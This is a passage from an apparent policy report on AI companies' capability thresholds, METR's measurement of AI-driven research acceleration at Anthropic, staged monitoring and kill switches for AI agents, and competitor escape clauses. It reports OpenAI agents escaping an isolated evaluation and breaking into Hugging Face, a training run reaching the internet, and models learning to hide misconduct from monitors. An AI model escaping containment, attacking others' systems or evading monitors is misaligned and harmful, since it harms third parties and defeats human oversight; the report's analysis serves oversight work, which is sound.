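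For example, suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index before AI helped with the research. The easy ideas then run out, and without AI the company would gain only 5 points this year. With AI it gains 10, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the observed trend hasn't changed. If AI lifted the gain to 13 points, that would be 2.6 times the rate without AI but only 1.3 times the old trend. To meet both parts of Anthropic's baseline, the gain would have to reach 20 points.

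Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well continue at the same pace. That is a fair reading of the original aim, but a company in this position could depend heavily on AI for its research, giving the AI opportunities for sabotage, and still be below the threshold. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage would have to cover that danger.

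### METR's measurement and Anthropic's determination

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speedup above twofold plausible.

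METR saw the private version and calculated from its numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

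METR published its own measurement on the same day, 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the company's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

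On this evidence, whether the threshold has been crossed depends on the burden of proof. Because the interval includes 2, a company that had to show a doubling would find the threshold uncrossed, while one that had to rule out a doubling would find it crossed. The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

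The estimate also rose as newer models entered the data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It later put the figure at 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not released, and an estimate based only on public models would have been several months behind.

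METR's ratio of 1.9 compares recent progress with Anthropic's own earlier trend, which is the kind of comparison one half of the baseline requires. But that half is defined by the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help, and METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. The ratio would be lower if recent progress were compared with a faster earlier period.

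The baseline also depends on the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the old rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate without AI would be about 1.18. The current rate is then about 1.6 times the rate without AI, and it would have to reach about 2.4 to be double. The 80% is a subjective estimate, so this arithmetic isn't conclusive, but it shows that 1.9 may be further from the threshold than it looks. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project, read the same public report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

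Anthropic's position changed within days, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the document the company filed for investors. In the 2 November version, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the technical report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In the 10 November version of the filing, it wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The last two statements are compatible, since the technical report assessed a single model and the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

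The words "observe or expect" made this determination possible. Including expected acceleration makes sense because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. A company that waits for the observed figure to pass 2 may therefore act months late.

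A forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a score. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

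## Alerts from models in use and how fast someone must respond

Anthropic had months to collect evidence about its research threshold, but a developer may have only minutes to respond if its AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, appears to be breaking into someone else's servers. To catch such cases in time, developers run monitors, which are programs, often AI models themselves, that read what a model does and send an alert when it looks dangerous. The threshold is the level of suspicion that triggers an alert. A person must then usually review the case and decide whether to stop the model.

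### From a session to a human decision

People can't read everything a widely used model does, and having a powerful model read it all would be expensive. Developers therefore check in stages. A cheap automated screen covers all the traffic, a slower and more capable one examines whatever the first flags, and people review only what the second also flags. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that this staged monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

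OpenAI described its stages more fully on 29 October. The table follows the account in Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

| Stage | What it examines | What it passes on, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | The model's internal activity | Anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest, to a reviewer model |
| Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools | Cases that still look suspicious, to an investigating agent |
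| Investigating agent | The agent's full history; it can also run code in isolation | Cases that may need intervention, to the next check or to staff |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript, compared with network logs and other records | Serious cases, to the security and training teams |

OpenAI includes the random 5% sample because it is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The sample would catch only about 1 in 20 of the cases the probes miss, so it is mainly useful for showing what kinds of cases those are.

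The system has changed a lot within a year. In March, OpenAI reviewed its internal coding agents after their sessions had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). That is enough to find patterns of bad behaviour, but an agent can do a lot of damage in a session that lasts hours.

At the last stage, human reviewers judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and then choose a response, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. OpenAI's August rule makes pausing the default when they can't settle whether the activity is concerning. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

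OpenAI also runs a version of the system when customers use tools with models above its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it doesn't routinely send those cases to its own reviewers. The system can pause the conversation, and business customers can choose to receive the alerts, in which case their staff may be the only people who see them.

Other developers' published policies contain less detail. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks of eleven developers. Six developers state explicitly that they monitor their models' output, and the other five are ambiguous or write only in general terms. About half describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Amazon has security centres that work around the clock, and xAI describes real-time alerts when a threshold is breached. Google DeepMind may add automated monitoring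 of a model's reasoning once the model is capable enough to undermine human control. The comparison covers only published frameworks, so companies may do more than it records.

### How many alerts people can read

Suppose a model handles a million sessions a day, 10 of which are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it sends 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is true because harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to 1.

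If a person needs 30 minutes to check an alert, one reviewer can check 16 in an eight-hour day, and the company needs 64 reviewers. So it adds a second automated stage, which removes 98% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones. That leaves about 20 false alerts and 8.6 true ones a day, which two reviewers can handle. About 3 in 10 alerts are now real, but the system catches 85.5% of the dangerous sessions (0.90 × 0.95) instead of 90%.

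The company might want to catch more dangerous sessions by lowering the threshold for flagging them. Suppose the lower threshold flags 99% of dangerous sessions and 1% of harmless ones, and the second stage works as well as before.

| Each day | Original setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from the first stage | 9 true, 1,000 false | 9.9 true, 10,000 false |
| Alerts left after the second stage | 8.6 true, 20 false | 9.4 true, 200 false |
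| Reviewers needed to read them all | 2 | 14 |
| Dangerous sessions found by two reviewers | 8.6 | 1.4 |

With 14 reviewers, the looser setting finds about six additional dangerous sessions a week. With two reviewers, it does much worse than the original setting, because they can read only 32 of about 209 alerts. The table assumes that reviewers choose which alerts to read at random. Ranking the alerts would help, but only if the monitor can identify the serious ones.

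The number of reviewers therefore limits where the company can set the threshold. Two reviewers can read 32 alerts a day, and about 9 of those will be true, leaving room for 23 false ones. The second stage lets through 1 false alert in 50, so the first stage can send it at most 1,150 false alerts a day, or 0.115% of all sessions. To make the first stage more sensitive, the company has to hire more reviewers or improve the second stage.

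A deadline makes the limit tighter. Suppose the company keeps one reviewer on duty day and night. The alerts would occupy the reviewer only about 60% of the time, but they arrive at random and sometimes come close together, so each would wait about 22 minutes on average before the reviewer opened it. The check takes another 30 minutes, for an average total of about 52 minutes, so the company would regularly miss a half-hour deadline.

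False alarms also prevent OpenAI from paging staff at all hours about every kind of work, according to Diario TI. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page someone at night. OpenAI limits paging for most other traffic to working hours and has switched it off for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The company did not give its monitors' detection rates in the October post, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above with real figures.

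### Log, warn or block

Software can also act on a result without waiting for a person. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) defines three modes for an automatic check. Monitor mode only logs a failure, warn mode sends an alert and lets the work continue, and block mode halts the work.

They tried their checks on a credit-scoring model. Before training, the software compared how often different age groups in the data received a favourable outcome. The ratio of these rates was 0.286, but it had to exceed 0.50 to pass. This failure would have stopped training in block mode, but in monitor mode it could have stayed in a log until an auditor found it.

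The choice between the modes depends largely on how much disruption a false alarm causes. In the example of a million sessions, blocking at the first stage would interrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions a day, and blocking after the second would interrupt 20. Twenty interruptions a day are a minor nuisance for a large service, but a major training run stopped that often would be nearly impossible to finish.

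Some events are suspicious enough to justify an automatic stop. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it should train its most advanced models with no live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. This check should produce few false alarms, because a model in that environment has no legitimate reason to be online.

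In October OpenAI was also working on software that would alert staff first, then pause the activity if nobody had ruled out a critical problem within 30 minutes. The software would apply the August rule automatically unless staff intervened, rather than relying on them to carry it out.

When a training sample sets off an alert, OpenAI keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged. If a model earns less reward when its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide that reasoning and continue the misconduct. The monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

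### The July and September incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running monitors for this kind of misbehaviour on those evaluations. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi's best guess is that the agents started trying to get out on 9 July and attacked on 11 July. Some time between 18 and 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

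OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors running, and they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out. In the real incident, the breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after they got out. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that its staff would have had time to intervene.

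This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check of it. The company had also expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the replay can't show how quickly the monitors would detect something new.

The replay also leaves out the human response, which had already failed once. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May, about six weeks before the attack, that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A faster monitor would not have helped much if people had treated its alert the same way.

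In September a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. This time the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run "did not stop automatically as expected", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, and OpenAI said this led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

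Detection and the start of the review had taken 18 minutes, so most of the delay came after a person had begun looking at the alert. OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule a month earlier. If this alert had the highest priority, the teams should have paused the run about two hours sooner. The published rule gave the duty to three teams without naming one person to decide, which may have contributed to the confusion.

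OpenAI then halted training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened its security, and resumed on 1 October.

On 9 November OpenAI announced a faster way to stop a run. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model's output. Each job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing output. When a researcher or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room rejects further requests from the job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that this doesn't depend on the job's own code, which varies between research teams and changes often. If Control Room fails, all the jobs lose access to the models.

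The maximum delay is 35 seconds from the order to stop. If an alert arrives within 15 minutes of the model getting out, the teams use their full 30 minutes to decide, and Control Room takes 35 seconds, a run like September's would end within about 46 minutes instead of nearly three hours. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but that would hardly matter in this example because people would still take 30 minutes to decide.

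CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often staff use it or how many stops were false alarms.

### When a released model needs a new evaluation

An alert usually concerns a single session or training run, but it can also be a sign that the tests that cleared the model were inadequate. In that case, stopping the session isn't enough. Developers have these main reasons to evaluate a model again after release: time has passed, they have trained it further, it has new tools, or something has gone wrong.

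Elapsed time is the easiest of these to enforce, since anyone can check a date. But under a calendar rule such as Microsoft's six-month reassessment, a model that changes a week after its evaluation could go almost six months without another.

Rules about further training fill part of that gap. Anthropic's original trigger, a fourfold rise in effective compute, would cover a major new training run but might miss a small update that changed how the model behaves. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers review their monitoring requirements after any model update, after a change in where or how people use the system, and when new signs of risk appear.

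New tools can put a model in situations that its evaluation never covered. Suppose a company tests a model that only answers questions, then connects it to an email account. The evaluation measured what the model would write to a user, which gives little indication of what it would send to strangers. In its November post, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to customers. OpenAI considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's access as well as its capabilities. These reviews cover large changes in access, but a developer also needs a rule for smaller ones, such as a team adding a tool to a model that its staff already use.

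An incident calls for new tests, because the existing ones failed to predict it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from before the Hugging Face disclosure. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. Building new evaluations before restoring access seems right, since rerunning the old ones would probably have produced the same reassuring result. But OpenAI chose to do this in one case, while a threshold-triggered duty would require it in every similar case. It would also make sense to run the new tests on other models that had passed the old ones.

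### Missing standards for monitoring

Response times are hard to compare between companies, partly because the field has no agreed way to measure them. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for NIST, the US standards agency, drew on workshops and a review of published work. It found broad agreement that monitoring after release is necessary, but best practices, validated methods and common terminology were "still nascent and scattered across the field", and practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance.

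Common terms for response times would help, because OpenAI's own figures start from three different events. The 30 minutes in the replay start when the agents get out. The 30-minute target for alerts in its August post starts when the monitoring system flags the activity, which could be much later. The 35 seconds start only when a person or software orders a stop. Another company could advertise a "30-minute response" and mean any of these. The legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents don't provide these common terms, since they run from 24 hours to 15 days and concern telling the authorities.

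Sidhu and colleagues propose guidelines that would fill some of these gaps. Each organisation would set a target for its mean time to detect an incident, in proportion to the risk, and decide in advance what happens if it misses the target, such as an external audit. The guidelines set no target for the time from detection to action, which was the slower part in September.

A mean detection time can also mislead. Suppose a company detects nine incidents in 10 minutes each and a tenth after a week. Its mean is about 17 hours, which is far from all ten detection times. If it had never found the tenth incident, its mean would have been 10 minutes, so a company can look faster by missing the hardest cases. Publishing the slowest detection time alongside the mean would help, though it would still leave out incidents that nobody found.

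The guidelines ask organisations to write down how many false and missed alerts they will tolerate, and to record those that occur. Organisations should recalibrate the alert thresholds on a schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and also after a model update, a change to the safety filters or a large shift in how people use the system, which banks and hospitals track with measures of drift. They should record each recalibration and check that it worked. Otherwise, staff tired of false alarms could quietly raise the threshold until the alerts stopped.

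The guidelines also allow organisations to filter out duplicate and minor alerts, but never alerts in high-severity categories or alerts about new kinds of anomaly. OpenAI's decision to switch off paging for internal Codex traffic could be consistent with this if someone still reads the serious cases soon enough to act.

Even well-calibrated monitors will miss some incidents. A study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of incidents. A response rule that applies only to automated alerts would not have covered those incidents, so reports from users and employees also need a response deadline and a named recipient.

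## What the duty requires and when it can be set aside

Crossing a threshold can require anything from another round of tests to stopping work on a model. Companies differ in how firmly they promise each action, and some allow themselves to relax a promise if a competitor is less careful.

### From another test to a withdrawal

The table lists actions from lightest to heaviest. Most examples come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

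| Action | Example of a rule | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test again | Anthropic, 2025: if tests can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold, treat it as over and check whether it needs the next level of protection too | "will" | Before release |
| Inform | Anthropic, 2026: after approving a Risk Report, share the decision with the board | "will" | "promptly" |
| Publish | Anthropic, 2026: analyse an internal model whose risks significantly exceed those already analysed in public | "will" | 30 days after the determination |
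| Add safeguards | Anthropic, 2026: if a model can help create new biological weapons, extend existing protections to more uses | "will" | None |
| Restrict access | Anthropic, 2025: limit who can use models with advanced hacking skills | "considering" | None |
| Withhold release | Anthropic, 2025: keep a model that could cause a catastrophe off the market until it has adequate safeguards | "not to train or deploy ... unless" | Lasts until the safeguards are ready |
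| Stop training | OpenAI, August 2026: pause an activity after a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless staff show that the alert is false | "expected to" | 30 minutes |
| Withdraw a model | Anthropic, 2026: no rule | None | None |

Anthropic's current policy sets exact deadlines for reports and reviews, but not for safeguards. Outsiders can see when a report is late, but they can't easily tell whether Anthropic has extended its protections soon enough.

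The word "will" doesn't always mark a firm duty. Anthropic "will complete" an external review in some cases, but in others it only "will work toward a practice of seeking" one. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic "will make a significant effort" to match it, but it would be hard to prove that an effort was too small. xAI commits to even less, listing steps it "may" take against an imminent threat.

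A company can sell a model it considers too dangerous for general release by restricting access to it. OpenAI wrote in September that Astra's Critical rating called for stronger safeguards. In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA reported.

### A model that crosses Anthropic's research threshold

If Anthropic concludes that one of its internal models crosses the threshold for automated AI research, the model counts as "highly capable" under version 3.4. Several duties depend on that classification.

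**Disclosure.** The 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis starts when Anthropic determines that a model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. Crossing the threshold doesn't itself start the deadline, though a model that crosses it would probably pose such risks. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether Anthropic meets the safety standard it recommends for the whole industry, and why the benefits justify the risks.

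**Safeguards.** Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also includes in-house testers who find more ways past the model's safeguards than participants in the company's public bug bounty programme. Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The developer would probably also need controls that its own chief executive could not get around. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to this standard unilaterally.

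**External review.** Anthropic must get an external review if the Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The reviewers see a version with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can disagree and recommend changes, but they can't block the model. Anthropic may make its decision before they finish, although it wants to move towards completing the review first.

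The review can come months after a model crosses the threshold. A model that crosses it just after the date one Risk Report covers might not appear in a report until seven months later, because Anthropic has up to 30 days to publish the first report and up to six months after that to publish the next. The reviewers' comments could take another five weeks. The analysis due within 30 days should appear much sooner, but review is compulsory only for Risk Reports.

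**Delay.** Whether Anthropic must delay development and release depends on its competitors.

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon develop a highly capable model | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or soon to have one, can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic's protections are weaker | Yes, until it matches them |
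| The same evidence, but Anthropic's protections are at least as good | No |
| At least one of them can't make such an argument | No |
| Too little evidence to tell | No |

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it is obliged to delay only in the first two cases in the table. Both require good evidence about what other companies are doing in private. Suppose five competitors are close to a highly capable model, and Anthropic is 90% sure of each one's safety argument. If these judgements are independent, it can be only 59% sure of all five (0.9 to the fifth power), which is not strong evidence.

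The first row probably won't apply often either. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The second row looks no more likely to apply at present. OpenAI, one of the closest competitors, has said it doubts that it can yet make safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation. So in late 2026 a model could very probably cross the threshold without obliging Anthropic to delay anything. The company did postpone training its next model in November, but it did so voluntarily.

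The November determination also exposed a gap in the definitions. It concerned the company's overall rate of progress, but the duties to obtain a review and to delay apply to a highly capable *model*, so somebody still has to decide which model, if any, they cover.

### What Anthropic promised before February 2026

Under the 2025 policy, the same model would probably have crossed the AI R&D-5 threshold, which covered models able to accelerate AI development dramatically. GovAI notes that Anthropic had already defined dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. For such models, Anthropic required security at least strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. Without that security, its public commitment implied that it would stop training and releasing them, whatever other companies did.

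Anthropic has also changed the burden of proof. In 2025 it promised to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Now it considers the research threshold met only if it determines that a model has reached it. METR's October estimate, whose range included a doubling, would have made it hard to meet the 2025 standard, but the current rule lets Anthropic decide either way.

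The rewrite also removed a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, which covered a model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer promises to do this, although Anthropic recommends that the industry make a similar argument and may include some of the same material in its Risk Reports.

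The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Anthropic had never fully defined the security standard for AI R&D-5, and the promise had an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

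GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's promises were conditional in principle, and that rewriting the policy changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards in place and the new one doesn't require them.

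### Clauses that refer to competitors

When METR set out the idea of these policies in 2023, it suggested escape clauses, but a company that used one would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

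The last condition doesn't guarantee much if the other developer is careless. If that developer's safeguards stop 60% of attacks, OpenAI can meet the condition with safeguards that stop 61%. Protection therefore depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

This clause may change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said on 18 August that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. In November, OpenAI was still using the level names High and Critical to rate models.

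Anthropic's current policy deals with the same problem through marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. If Anthropic judges that the industry's models pose a high risk, it can still go ahead partly because its own model adds little. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the decision also needs approval at a level above the chief executive.

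Each step in this reasoning can be correct while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each raises the existing risk by 10%. Each can say that its contribution is small, but together they raise the risk by 61% (1.1 to the fifth power is 1.61). Each later company also measures its contribution against a level of risk that earlier releases have already raised. Anthropic limits the problem by promising to say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small, but this promise doesn't cap the total risk.

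### Whether a lone pause makes people safer

Anthropic defends the 2026 change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

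The argument can be correct, but only if pausing would increase the careless competitor's risk by more than it reduces the careful company's own. In an invented example, a careful company's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and a careless rival's models add 3. If the careful company pauses, its 1 point disappears, but the rival may become more dangerous, perhaps because it had been copying the careful company's safeguards. The pause helps if the rival's risk rises to 3.5 points, because the total falls from 4 to 3.5, but it does harm if the rival's risk rises to 5.

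A pause by one company therefore backfires only if it adds more risk elsewhere than it removes at that company. It could also reduce the risk from a rival that had been skipping safety work to keep up.

Critics of letting the duty yield to competition can use the same arithmetic. As models become more dangerous, the careful company's contribution to the risk grows, so a pause removes more of it. But competition is likely to be most intense then too, because the most capable models are worth the most money. A duty that yields to competition is therefore likely to be set aside just when a pause would remove the most risk. And if every company has such a clause, each can point to another as its reason to continue.

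Another defence is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences for the company were very severe. GovAI accepts much of this. It sees three options for a company that can't meet its own standard: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. It prefers the last. GovAI thinks the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

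GovAI still considers the loss real. Breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, while a pause would have been a credible sign of danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies release won't have the same effect. GovAI was less worried than other critics, partly because it had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. It thinks Anthropic could have kept more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

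GovAI's other objection is that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had already said that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. Anthropic has since done more. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei's November proposals would let regulators block releases, and even internal training, when the risks were unacceptable. Competitors under the same regulator would face the same rule, which removes much of the case for an escape clause. But the rule wouldn't bind companies in China, whose models Amodei estimates are six to 12 months behind.

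A deeper disagreement is whether having a careful company at the front helps at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If even Anthropic's standards are far too low, as he believes, then running both races does more harm than good. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, and says Amodei concedes this. If so, Anthropic could pause for a while without losing all of its influence.

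### Which premises can be tested

OpenAI says its autumn pause hurt it competitively and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Outsiders could check for competitive harm by comparing customer numbers and the gap between companies' models before and after the pause. A six-week pause would lose about half of a three-month lead if the rival kept its pace. But these pauses were short, so they reveal little about the effects of a year-long one.

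Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, which supports the idea that practices spread. GovAI fears that weaker promises will spread too. Comparing each company's policy before and after Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 would help test this, though OpenAI's competitor clause can't be an imitation because it came ten months before the rewrite.

Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold, less than nine months after it removed the promise to pause. This is what we would expect if milder consequences make companies more honest. But the company made the declaration in a filing for investors, who can sue if a company hides something important, so the legal risk might explain it equally well.

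Other premises are much harder to test. Nobody can observe whether a lone pause would have persuaded governments to act, or whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise under pressure. The numbers in the example of the careful company and its rival can't be measured either, because they concern a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

OpenAI has proposed a way to avoid one company having to pause alone. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports OpenAI's view that global standards would help solve collective action problems. At the end of November, its leaders went further and suggested shared limits on capability, according to InfoCom. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a limit, so careful companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

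Limits shared between laboratories require a common measurement. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

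### Rewriting a rule before it binds

A company can avoid a duty without an escape clause by changing the duty before a model triggers it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within Anthropic's structure. Anthropic must publish the new version and record the differences, but can do so on the day the change takes effect. It issued version 3.0 and four revisions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

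Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review. Other revisions loosened it. In July, Anthropic reduced the group that must receive unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, saying that some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

Revisions can be hard to judge from outside. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. It began applying that standard later the same month. Anthropic reasoned, plausibly, that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting past the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. But a company that had failed to meet the original standard in time could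 have made the same change.

Deleting a capability category from a policy removes the duty attached to it. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, and GovAI notes that the company dropped it in February 2026 without explanation. Version 3.4 has no threshold for hacking, so a model like Astra, whose hacking ability triggered stronger safeguards at OpenAI, would not trigger a duty at Anthropic for that ability alone.

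A company could limit this power without giving it up. It could announce a weaker rule some months before the rule takes effect, or keep applying the old rule to any model already in training. Either would let the company correct a mistake but make it harder to weaken a duty just because a particular model was about to trigger it.

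## Who holds the duty inside an AI company

Inside a developer, the duty to act on a threshold divides into five functions:

- producing the result, which means running the evaluation and writing up the findings
- making the determination
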